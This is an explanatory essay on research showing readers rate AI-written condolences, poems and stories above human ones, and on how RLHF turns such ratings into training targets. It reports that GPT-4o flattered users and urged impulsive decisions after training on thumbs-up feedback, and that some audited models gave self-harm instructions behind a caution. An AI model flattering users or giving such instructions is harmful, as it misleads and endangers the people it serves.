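# When people prefer AI-written empathy, poetry and advice: what this means for training AI on human preferences

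## How human judgements become the aim of an AI model

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write condolences, poems and advice, and researchers have compared these texts with what people write. Typically, they ask readers to rate each text without saying who or what wrote it, and readers often rate the AI-written texts higher. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that readers thought ChatGPT's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line volunteers. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found higher ratings for AI-written relationship advice, and lay readers have shown a similar leaning towards AI-written poetry. These results are hard to interpret because similar ratings help to produce the models. Companies ask people which of two outputs they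 prefer, then train the model to write more like the preferred one. The experiments are good news about this training if such ratings track what is good for the reader, but if they track something else, the training aims at that instead.

### From a choice to a score

This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a reward (a number that grades the attempt), and adjusts itself so that attempts with higher rewards become more likely. This works well when someone can write a formula for the reward, as with points in a video game, but nobody has a formula for how consoling a message is.

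*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons in place of a formula for good behaviour. The software controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the software to score well on it. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method is attractive because people need only recognise good behaviour, not perform or define it. It is safer to assume that people can recognise a good backflip than a good condolence message, because it may take months to find out whether the message helped.

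OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types), and the language model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts here.
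2. The model produces several outputs for one prompt, and a contractor ranks them. Every pair within the ranking counts as a comparison, so a ranking of nine outputs yields 36. A separate network, the reward model, trains on the comparisons until it can give any output a score that predicts what contractors would choose.
3. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty holds it near the model from step 1, since unrestrained pursuit of the score tends to turn up outputs that score well for bad reasons.

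Nobody has to read the answers in step 3, because the reward model scores them in place of the raters. It passes on whatever the raters' choices had in common, including habits they might not defend if someone pointed them out. The training had a large effect on quality as the contractors judged it. They preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

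The scores rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Write rA and rB for the scores of outputs A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

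Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 60 choose A. Fitting the model means finding the score gap d = rA − rB that makes these choices most probable. This is the d that maximises 60 ln P + 40 ln(1 − P), where P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The maximum is at P = 0.6, so exp(−d) = 40/60 and d = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If 90 raters had chosen A, the gap would be ln(90/10), or about 2.20. The choices determine only the gap, so scores of 10.41 and 10 fit the 60–40 split exactly as well as scores of 0.41 and 0.

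In practice, 100 people rarely rate the same pair. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were judged by only one contractor each because of cost, so the reward model had to estimate the odds from many similar pairs. Its predictions matched contractors' choices about 72% of the time, roughly as often as two contractors agreed with each other.

Much of the information in people's judgements is lost along the way. The gap of 0.41 depends only on how many raters chose A, so it would be the same whether the 60 slightly preferred A or found B offensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; November 2026 version) describes early work that let raters show the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the training kept only which side they favoured. The gap would also be the same if all 100 people were unsure and happened to split 60–40, or if two groups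 firmly wanted different things from a message. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods more broadly for treating people's preferences as homogeneous and static. An output can also win without being good, because raters compare it only with the alternative on the screen.

Step 3 pushes the model towards the higher score, so a 60–40 preference for A among raters can lead the model to write like A almost every time. None of this would matter much if the model wrote like A only 60% of the time.

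### What laboratories train on now

According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the basic template is still to collect preferences, fit a reward model and train against it. But this is now a smaller share of training. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference training mostly shapes style and qualities that are hard to quantify.

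AI models have also taken over some of the rating. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. The AI rater may work from a list of written principles or from a rubric, which is a set of criteria written for a particular prompt. The leading laboratories have not disclosed how they balance human and AI ratings in their latest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help with "preference selection", but describes the aim of this phase of training as behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's rewards are meant to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, and whether users like them.

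Human preference is one ingredient among several, and presumably a minor one for mathematical proofs. But no program can check whether a condolence, a poem or a piece of personal advice is good, so the reward has to come from somebody's judgement of the text or from an AI's imitation of that judgement.

### Seven things that all go by the name of preference

An invented case shows how much depends on who judges and when. Maryam's brother died three weeks ago. Late one night she writes about it on a support forum, saying that the evenings are the worst, and gets two replies. An AI model wrote message A, three paragraphs that name her grief and guilt, assure her that both are natural and suggest some small things to try when she cannot sleep. A volunteer whose sister died wrote message B: "The evenings were the worst for me too. I'm here tomorrow at nine if you want to talk."

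| Measure | What happens in the invented case | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Third party's blind rating | A paid rater, who does not know the authors, finds A fuller and kinder. | A |
| Recipient's blind rating | Maryam does not know the authors either. She notices that B picked up her remark about the evenings. | B |
| Rating with the author named | The paid rater learns that an AI wrote A and marks it down. | Level |
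| Advance choice | Before any message arrives, the forum asks Maryam who should reply. She asks for a person. | B |
| Later behaviour | Over the next month she opens a chat with the AI most nights and writes to the volunteer twice. | A |
| Later wellbeing | Six months on, the two talks with the volunteer have done more for her sleep and her spirits. | B |
| Endorsement on reflection | After a year she is glad of the AI on the worst nights, but wishes she had leaned on it less. | B |

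A company could train a model on any of these rows, and each would give it a different preference target, which is the preference, as measured in a particular way, that the model learns to satisfy. The rows are made up, and the evidence that real measurements differ in this way is stronger for some rows than for others.

The evidence is weakest for the difference between the stranger and the recipient. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked people what they had felt when they wrote a text and compared the answers with what outside readers inferred. The outside readers were often wrong, though AI models almost always did better than human readers. This is a reason to doubt that a paid rater knows what Maryam needs, but the experiment tested how well readers identified emotions, not how they rated replies. When recipients have rated replies themselves,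 they have tended to agree with the strangers. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) describe an earlier study whose participants wrote about a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from a person or an AI. The AI-written replies scored higher on every measure, including how far people felt heard. Maryam is probably an exception in this respect. Participants in the same study gave lower ratings to replies labelled as AI-written, which fits the third row.

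The gap between rating a message and choosing who should send it is better established. Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves in short scenes of suffering, such as one about a father who dies in his sleep just before a visit. Participants then picked a reply from one of two decks of cards, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". *The AI empathy paradox*, an article on Inzlicht's website, reports that people picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time across four studies. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher when they picked them. People rated only the replies they had asked for, so the ratings are not strictly comparable, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

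The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to those deck choices, puts human replies ahead by 0.28 to 0.49. Using the ratings that the same people gave a moment later puts the AI's replies ahead instead. Both calculations are sound, but people were answering different questions, first whom they wanted to hear from and then how good a text was. A designer can't work out from a reward model which of the two questions to ask.

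Later behaviour is also ambiguous. Maryam's nightly chats could mean that the AI helps her, or that she has slipped into a habit that keeps her from sleep and from other people. Ouyang and colleagues note that a business building on a language model may want users to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which is not necessarily what the users want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes more generally that a click on a link may neither benefit the person nor reflect what they value. Wellbeing and endorsement on reflection are meant to capture what clicks miss, but they can also disagree, since a person may knowingly prefer a painful truth to a comfort that would have left them happier.

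### Which of these the training records

Ordinary preference training records the top row of the table, or something close to it. The InstructGPT contractors mostly judged replies to prompts that other people had written, and they could not see where or why anyone would use the answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned the preferences of a particular group of paid workers, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. They do not claim that this was the right group.

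One difference from the experiments is that raters in training compare one AI output with another, so there is no human author to favour or mark down. Their ratings therefore don't measure whether people would rather hear from a person. They reflect only the qualities of the text that make one output look better than the other. Blind ratings reflect the same qualities, which is why the experiments on empathy, poetry and advice are informative about training.

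Some ratings come from the recipients themselves. Chatbots invite users to mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sometimes show them two replies to choose between. Some companies train on these ratings, and others use them only to compare models. Lambert reports an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should rate the reply. That person may seem the better judge, but people who have just stated an opinion may reward the reply that shares it. The worry is that this encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

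In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Three days after releasing it, the company began to withdraw it because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI thinks the user feedback probably made the problem worse. In its notice about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

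That would move the target to a lower row of the table, where the judgements are much harder to collect. A contractor can compare two messages in about a minute, but Maryam needs a year to form her considered view. By then she has read hundreds of messages, and nobody, including Maryam, could say with much confidence how far her view depends on any one of them.

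## Empathy: why AI replies are rated as more caring

Most research on AI empathy uses the first measure in the table above, a stranger's blind rating. In an early and influential study, Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that patients had posted on a Reddit forum, where verified doctors had answered them, and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Health professionals then rated both sets of answers without knowing who had written them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of such studies, reports that the raters found 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations.

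These doctors were probably easy to beat, because they were answering strangers on a public forum and ChatGPT wrote longer replies. But AI was also rated as more empathic in most later studies. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) pooled 13 comparisons and estimated a 73% chance that raters find ChatGPT more empathic than a health worker.

AI's lead is somewhat smaller for short empathic replies in general. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that puts the lead at d = 0.55. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.55 means a randomly chosen AI reply outscores a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. The source is probably *A Meta-Analysis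 comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, a short companion to the review *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026). *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same estimate from that work, 0.54, and all 19 of the results behind it favour AI.

### Against selected writers and crisis volunteers

Ovsyannikova and colleagues gave the human writers a better chance of competing with AI than the doctors had. They prepared ten short first-person accounts, five of happy events and five of painful ones. Ten people recruited online replied to all ten, and a panel of graduate students and research assistants picked the five most compassionate writers. For the later experiments, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account.

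Raters saw one human and one AI reply side by side. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected the feelings in the account, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was (with the last score reversed). They then chose the reply that better addressed the account. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data.

| Experiment | Raters | Human writers | AI compassion score | Human compassion score |
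|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Selected lay writers | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 197 | Selected lay writers | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 247 | Crisis volunteers | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 58 | Crisis volunteers | 3.91 | 3.41 |

The gap in the first experiment is d = 0.73, but this d is the gap divided by how much it varied between raters, so it is not comparable with the 0.55 above. About half the raters in experiments 2 and 3, and all of them in experiment 4, knew which replies came from AI, which narrowed the gap. Among raters who did not know, AI replies scored 0.65 points higher than the selected writers' and 0.83 higher than the crisis volunteers'. These raters preferred the AI reply to the volunteer's in 74% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score gap of ln(74/26), or about 1.05, so a reward model fitted to such choices would push a language model firmly towards GPT-4's style.

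The 556 raters are enough to show how people judge these particular replies, but the five volunteers are too few to represent crisis workers in general, and they had trained to help people over the telephone. Their replies scored no higher than those of the selected lay writers. Either crisis training adds little to a single written message, or lay raters do not notice what it adds.

In experiment 4, raters also judged how well each reply showed understanding, validated the person's feelings and expressed care. AI replies scored higher on all three, with the largest gap on care (d = 1.02, compared with 0.51 for understanding and 0.59 for validation). These scores statistically accounted for part of the AI replies' higher compassion ratings. But saying that replies seem compassionate because they seem caring doesn't explain much, and the cause must be something in the text.

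### The template

Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the wording of the replies. Their first study used 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Twenty-seven freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, and three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) wrote 303. Raters who did not know who wrote each reply gave the human replies an average of 3.71 out of 5 for empathy, while the three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20.

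The researchers then labelled each phrase by its function, using ten categories they call tactics. The examples below are invented replies to Maryam, the bereaved woman in the case above.

| Tactic | Letter in the template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "It sounds as if the evenings are hardest." |
| Validation | V | "Anyone would feel that way." |
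| Empowerment | E | "You'll find your way through this." |
| Reappraisal | R | "You couldn't have prevented it." |
| Advice | A | "Try a short walk before bed." |
| Information | I | "Poor sleep is common after a death." |
| Self-disclosure | none | "My sister died too." |
| Assistance | none | "I'm here tomorrow at nine." |
| Questioning | none | "What was he like?" |

People and models used about the same number of different tactics, a little over five per reply on average, but the models used the same few almost every time. Paraphrasing appeared in 97% to 100% of the models' replies, validation in 90% to 96%, and advice in 89% to 99%. None of the models' 303 replies contained self-disclosure, compared with 17% of the freelancers' replies. The models' replies also seldom included a question or an offer to help in person.

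The order of the tactics was also predictable. The researchers described it with a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text:

`^X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

The caret marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean any of the letters inside them, a plus sign means one or more times, and a question mark makes the item optional. A matching reply may open with an emotional expression, must then paraphrase or validate, and then alternates between two groups of tactics. A shorter reply also counts if it stops at the end of any group from the first [AIP]+ onwards.

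One of GPT-4 Turbo's replies went to a person whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. It fits the template as follows:

| Part of the template | Content of the reply |
|---|---|
| X? | An expression of sorrow |
| [PV]+ | A summary of the rage and frustration, with the assurance that strong feelings about a game are understandable |
| [XE]? | An expression of concern |
| [AIP]+ | A restatement of the extreme reactions and self-harm |
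| [VXER]+ | Approval of the person for recognising the problem |
| [AIP]+ | Time limits, breathing exercises, physical exercise and positive self-talk, mostly with a reason for each |
| [VXER]+ | A reminder that it is only a game and that losing is part of learning |
| [AIP]+ | Suggestions to talk to someone trusted and to consider a therapist |

Some further reassurance and advice follow, so the template covers 81% of the reply.

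The template fitted between 83% and 90% of each model's replies in this first study, and 40% of the freelancers'. But the researchers had built it from these same replies, so the figures overstate how well it fits. Their second study is a better test. Three newer models wrote 2,962 replies to 1,000 other posts, and the template fitted 60% to 83% of them. It fitted only 6% of the human replies, which were the most popular comment of at least 100 words on each post. An AI model labelled the tactics in this study, and its accuracy was middling on some of them, including validation.

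The template is also fairly loose. The two alternating groups contain seven of the ten tactics, and any sequence of those seven will fit the alternating pattern. The template mainly requires an opening that reflects the person's feelings back to them, followed by a long stretch with no personal stories, offers of help or questions. This largely explains the 6% figure, since 68% of the Reddit comments included self-disclosure. Maryam's two messages differ in the same way. Message A fits because it names her feelings, calls them natural and gives advice. Message B doesn't fit, even at the start, because it consists of a shared experience and an offer to talk.

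The template may well explain the high ratings, since paraphrasing and validation are obvious ways to show the understanding that raters reward. But Gueorguieva and colleagues did not vary the template to see whether ratings changed, and they describe what models write without claiming that the pattern is the most effective one. Another possible explanation is that the models avoid mistakes. They used the tactics in nearly the same order of popularity as the freelancers did, but much more uniformly, as one would expect if they had learned what a typical supportive reply looks like and left out the oddities. Clumsy replies lower the human average, and the models rarely produce them.

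In either case, a rater who sees only a few replies has no reason to mind that AI replies are similar. Each rater in the first study read four to eight replies. Preference training has the same problem, because a contractor who compares two condolences cannot tell that the model has sent the better one, in slightly different words, to thousands of other people.

### Length, effort and the single message

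Length alone cannot explain the ratings. The freelancers' replies averaged 234 words and scored 3.71, while Llama 3.1's averaged 147 words and scored 4.14. Longer replies may still have helped ChatGPT in the comparison with doctors on Reddit, because a very short answer leaves little room for sympathy.

Lack of effort is a more plausible explanation, since doctors and crisis volunteers have other people to attend to. But the freelancers had time and were earning $18 to $30 an hour, typically spending one and a half to two hours on 10 to 17 replies. Shi and colleagues also cite research in which an incentive to write better replies did not narrow the gap. Effort probably does explain some of the doctors' low ratings. In another study covered by the review of doctor–patient communication, 64 patients rated the empathy of ChatGPT's answers 4.18 on average and that of expert physicians' answers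 2.70. That gap is about 1.5 points, while the freelancers trailed by less than 0.5. The comparison is rough because the studies used different raters and questions, but it suggests that time and pay remove a good part of the gap, though not all of it.

The freelancers' instructions may also have lowered their ratings. The researchers asked them to write as a close friend and told them not to feel any pressure to write at length, but asked the models to write as a peer supporter. A close friend might reasonably send a less complete reply, and a stranger would rate it without the friendship behind it.

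A third objection is that the raters were not the people in distress, but Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which recipients also favoured the AI-written replies. In their own, more realistic experiments, participants said whether they wanted to talk to a person or an AI, then had a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, assigned at random. Participants knew which they were talking to, and only those who had asked for the AI rated its support as better than a person's. This knowledge may account for much of the difference from blind studies, so the experiments do not settle whether live conversation itself weakens AI's advantage.

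The format of a single written message probably favours AI. All the comparisons in the meta-analysis of health workers used text, and most experiments on empathy allow only one reply, which gives an advantage to a reply that sympathises, explains and advises all at once. A question such as "What was he like?" is a good way to start a conversation with Maryam, but a rater who will never see her answer may find it thin.

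### Whether people can learn it

If people rated AI replies higher only because they liked AI's style, practice in supporting others would not help much unless people copied that style. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of practice by asking 968 people in the United States to comfort someone in three text conversations of about four minutes each. GPT-4o played the other person, who had, for example, lost a job or a parent. Between conversations, one group received nothing, one watched two short videos by a communication expert, one received feedback from an AI coach, and one received both.

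The researchers scored participants on six behaviours in each conversation. Encouraging the other person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding raised the score, while giving unrequested advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings lowered it. Scores could range from −12 to 12. Coaching raised them by 0.98 standard deviations, or about 2.9 points, compared with 0.55 standard deviations for the videos and 1.26 for both together. The conversations did not get significantly longer.

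GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached the participants and scored them, so they might just have learned to please it. To check this, the researchers showed pairs of conversations to 150 other people and asked which would make someone feel more heard. These raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% at five points and 93% at ten. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time. This seems a little high, because the curve they fitted to the choices gives 51% at one point and 65% at five, which implies about 58% for a gain of 2.9 points. Even so, the untrained raters tended to agree with GPT-4o about which conversation was better.

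The gains did not come from imitating AI. A version of the template's opening appeared in about one in eight conversations, and it became no more common with coaching. Participants rarely copied the coach's suggested sentences, and their messages remained far more varied than those of four models given the same task, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. However, the best human conversations were somewhat more alike than average ones, so some sameness may come with doing the task well.

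The coach's rules only partly match the AI template. Both favour validation and paraphrasing, but the rules also encourage questions, which the models in the template study seldom asked, and penalise unrequested advice, which those models gave in most replies. This is not necessarily a fault, since people who post on a support forum may want advice. Still, replies can be rated highly for empathy even when they show habits that communication experts teach people to drop.

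The trial also helps explain why well-meaning people score poorly: they can feel for someone without showing it in their reply. Participants who described themselves as more empathetic did no better than the rest. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown understanding well, while the examiner agreed in 9% of cases. AI's higher ratings therefore reflect, at least in part, a real skill at expressing empathy, which people can improve within 20 minutes. Nobody has shown that the improvement lasts beyond the session or that it helps people in real distress.

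### Caring words in a crisis

A reply can express care well and still be the wrong reply. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets. Roughly 40% of the messages suggested a crisis, most often suicidal thoughts. Each model answered every message three times, and gpt-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists and mental health practitioners had helped write.

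| Model | Average score | Harmful, all messages | Harmful, self-harm messages | Typical manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | At most 1.2% | Encouraging, with helplines and practical steps |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% | Formal and factual, with little warmth |
| grok-4-fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% | At its worst, a brief caution followed by instructions |
| llama-4-scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% | At its worst, a disclaimer followed by instructions |
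| gpt-4o-mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% | Often a stock apology and a referral |

A model's warmth did not reliably indicate how safe its answers were. DeepSeek's model was among the safest, although its answers were emotionally flat. Grok's and Llama's harmful answers typically opened with a word of caution, then gave the dangerous information the person had asked for. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues call this an illusion of empathy. The model gpt-4o-mini often replied that it was sorry the person felt this way and could not provide the help they needed, and these replies usually scored a 3. All five models had trouble with indirect messages, such as a factual question that might come from someone planning to hurt themselves.

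The audit included no human replies, so it cannot show that a crisis volunteer would have done better. The model that scored the replies was also one of the models tested, although it gave itself the lowest average. Its scores were within a point of the human experts' 84% of the time, while two experts' scores were that close to each other 95% of the time. Most of the models were small or fast versions from 2024 and 2025, so their failure rates don't reliably predict those of the best models of late 2026. The separation between tone and substance is less likely to depend on the model. The reply about the video game listed professional help sixth, after time limits and breathing exercises, although the person had mentioned self-harm. Inzlicht, one of the researchers behind the crisis-volunteer comparison, makes a similar distinction in the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more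 empathetic than human crisis responders*. He thinks chatbots can offer surface-level compassion that people find useful, but not the deeper care that reaches the root of a mental disorder.

Average ratings are also poor at detecting rare failures. Suppose 2.8% of a model's replies were harmful, as Grok's were across all messages, and raters noticed every one and gave it a 1 instead of about 4.1. The model's average would fall by less than 0.09 points, which is small compared with AI's 0.83-point lead over crisis volunteers in the blind comparison.

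## Poetry and fiction: where lay and trained readers part

In the Toronto experiments, crisis volunteers scored no higher for compassion than selected lay writers, possibly because lay raters do not notice what training adds. Literature offers a better test of that idea because universities train people to write and judge it, and researchers have shown the same passages to trained and lay readers. The two groups disagree about ordinary AI prose. The most widely reported experiment, however, was about poetry, and few of its participants read much poetry.

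### Ten poets and their imitations

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh compared poems by ten well-known poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky, with imitations by GPT-3.5, which was already out of date. They asked the model for a short poem in the style of each poet and kept the first five results for each, rather than choosing the best.

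In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five AI imitations of that poet, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from random guessing. With more than 16,000 guesses, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People were more likely to judge a poem human-written if an AI had written it, and the five poems least often judged human-written were all by real poets. People who were more confident in their guesses were slightly less accurate.

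Another 696 people rated ten poems, five by poets and five by GPT-3.5, on 14 qualities such as rhythm, imagery and overall quality. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale (d = 0.67), so a randomly chosen rating of an AI poem would be higher than one of a human poem about 68% of the time. The AI poems also scored higher on every other quality except originality, where there was no clear difference. Some participants were told beforehand that AI wrote all ten poems. This lowered their ratings, but they were told the same thing about both groups of poems, so it cannot explain the gap.

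Ratings of the fourteen qualities mostly rose and fell together. The average correlation between two qualities was 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always moved in step. Readers probably formed one general impression of each poem and scored most qualities to match, so the ratings provide less evidence than fourteen independent measures would. Originality was a notable exception, because the people who thought the AI poems were better overall did not think they were more original.

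The small number of poems is a bigger weakness. All five AI poems outscored all five human ones, so a single unpopular human poem can't have produced the result. If authorship made no difference to the scores, a split like this would happen by chance one time in 252. But each of the ten poems was either by a different poet or in a different poet's style, so nobody compared a poem by Whitman with an imitation of Whitman. The human poems included T. S. Eliot's satire on the readers of a Boston newspaper that no longer exists, and the AI poems included one in the manner of Byron about a beautiful, sad woman. Readers may have preferred the AI poems because their subjects were more appealing.

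### How pleasure becomes a clue to authorship

Porter and Machery explain the two results together, in four steps:

1. The AI poems are easier to understand. Their subjects are obvious and they rarely use complex metaphors.
2. Readers without the time or interest for close study enjoy them more.
3. The same readers expect AI poems to be worse than human ones.
4. When they enjoy a poem, they therefore conclude that a person wrote it.

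Good evidence supports the first step. When people explained their guesses, they used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. The fourth step also fits the data. Readers who were told nothing about authorship were more likely to guess that a person had written a poem when it was by AI than when it was by a human. This difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for each reader's rating of each poem. But readers gave their ratings and guesses together, so suspecting that a person wrote a poem may also have raised its ratings.

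The second step is plausible, though Porter and Machery did not vary how difficult a poem was. An experiment could give readers an easy and a hard poem by the same poet, or have a model write obscure verse. Without such a comparison, rhythm and rhyme could explain the result instead. The AI poems led most on rhythm (d = 0.85), and 89% of them rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human poems.

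Rhyme may also have misled the guessers directly. They leaned towards "human" for poems that rhymed on every line, perhaps because they thought rhyming was hard for an AI. The evidence for this tendency did not meet Porter and Machery's own statistical threshold. If the tendency is real, people noticed a useful clue but drew the wrong conclusion from it, which would explain how they did worse than chance.

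These participants were lay readers. In the first experiment, 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not at all familiar with the poet whose work they saw. More experienced participants guessed no better, but they were too few, and had too little experience, to show much about trained readers.

### A rhyme rule that beats the readers

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all 50 AI poems. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he reports finding no original or interesting thought, metaphor or phrase in them, with one arguable exception. One supposed imitation of Chaucer was a copy of the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49 poems, 47 used a metre that alternates stressed and unstressed syllables, and 42 consisted of four-line stanzas. Even the imitations of Whitman, who is famous for free verse, rhymed.

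This narrow range allowed Davis to write a simple rule. It classes a poem as AI-written if it is

- a Shakespearean sonnet,
- a single couplet, or
- a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB (in pairs) or ABAB (on alternate lines).

The rule correctly classifies about 88% of both the AI and the human poems. It gets six of the 50 human poems wrong, and five of those are Shakespeare's sonnets. Like the template for empathic replies, it was derived from the same texts it sorts, so its accuracy is somewhat inflated. Davis also tried it on an anthology of 702 poems, where it was right 85% of the time. That test shows how often the rule mistakes human poems for AI ones, but not how well it would detect poems from another model. Even so, the rule undermines the claim in the title of Porter and Machery's paper that AI poetry is "indistinguishable" from human poetry. The poems were easy to tell apart,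 but the readers did not know how. Davis expects that five examples of each kind would have been enough to teach them.

Davis also objects to the choice of poets. Most of the ten did not write for a mass audience, and he suggests that Longfellow, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have been better received. The method supports his objection, because Porter and Machery left out each poet's ten most popular poems on the website they used, and four of the five Chaucer poems in the full collection were in Middle English. The human poems were therefore harder, and probably less appealing, than what a typical reader thinks of as a good poem. The experiment shows that lay readers preferred simple verse to difficult verse, and a person could have written the simple verse.

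Davis agrees with Porter and Machery about why readers liked the AI poems. He thinks Whitman's real poem is incomparably better than its imitation, and that this is close to an objective truth, but he allows that preferring the cheerful, shallow one "may be perfectly reasonable". A person can want something undemanding to read, just as someone can prefer a pop song to a string quartet without being mistaken about either. Porter and Machery asked participants to rate quality, but many may have rated how much they enjoyed the poem instead. A preference target built on their ratings would treat enjoyment and quality as the same thing. Ratings also can't settle whether a trained reader's idea of quality should count for more.

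### Unsigned poems before AI

Readers had trouble judging unsigned poems long before AI wrote any. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the literary critic I. A. Richards described giving his students 13 poems without the authors' names and collecting their comments. According to George Orwell's 1944 account of the book, which Davis quotes, the students praised what Orwell called "spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes and a sentimental ballad by "Woodbine Willie", the pen name of an army chaplain. They were cool towards a sonnet by John Donne, and one of them called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read.

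Orwell picked out comments that startled him, so his account does not show how common such judgements were. But the students were taught by a literary critic and presumably read more poetry than most of Porter and Machery's participants, and many of them still liked the poems that critics thought poor. Some interest in literature is evidently not enough to make a person's blind ratings agree with expert opinion. The difficulty of the poems can't be the whole reason for the disagreement, since many students also sneered at D. H. Lawrence's "The Piano", which is easy to follow.

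Donne's reputation was then at its height, and Orwell thought most of the students would have been awed by his name. If so, people's admiration for great poets depends partly on knowing whom they are supposed to admire. This complicates using famous poets as a standard. When readers rate an AI poem above one by Eliot, they may be missing what is good in Eliot or honestly reporting that he gives them little pleasure, and quite possibly both.

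### Short stories

Most people find stories easier to judge than poems because they have more practice with them. In August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg published a study of short fiction in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, and the AI stories scored higher on average for quality and engagement. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reported that people appreciated the AI stories more, particularly when they wrongly believed that a person had written them.

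Weisberg's explanation resembles Porter and Machery's. She suggests that AI prose is clearer, more direct and easier to process, and notes that the AI stories usually stated their themes outright, while the human ones left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did. Again, nobody seems to have varied these features on their own. With only three stories in each group, some other difference between the groups could be responsible.

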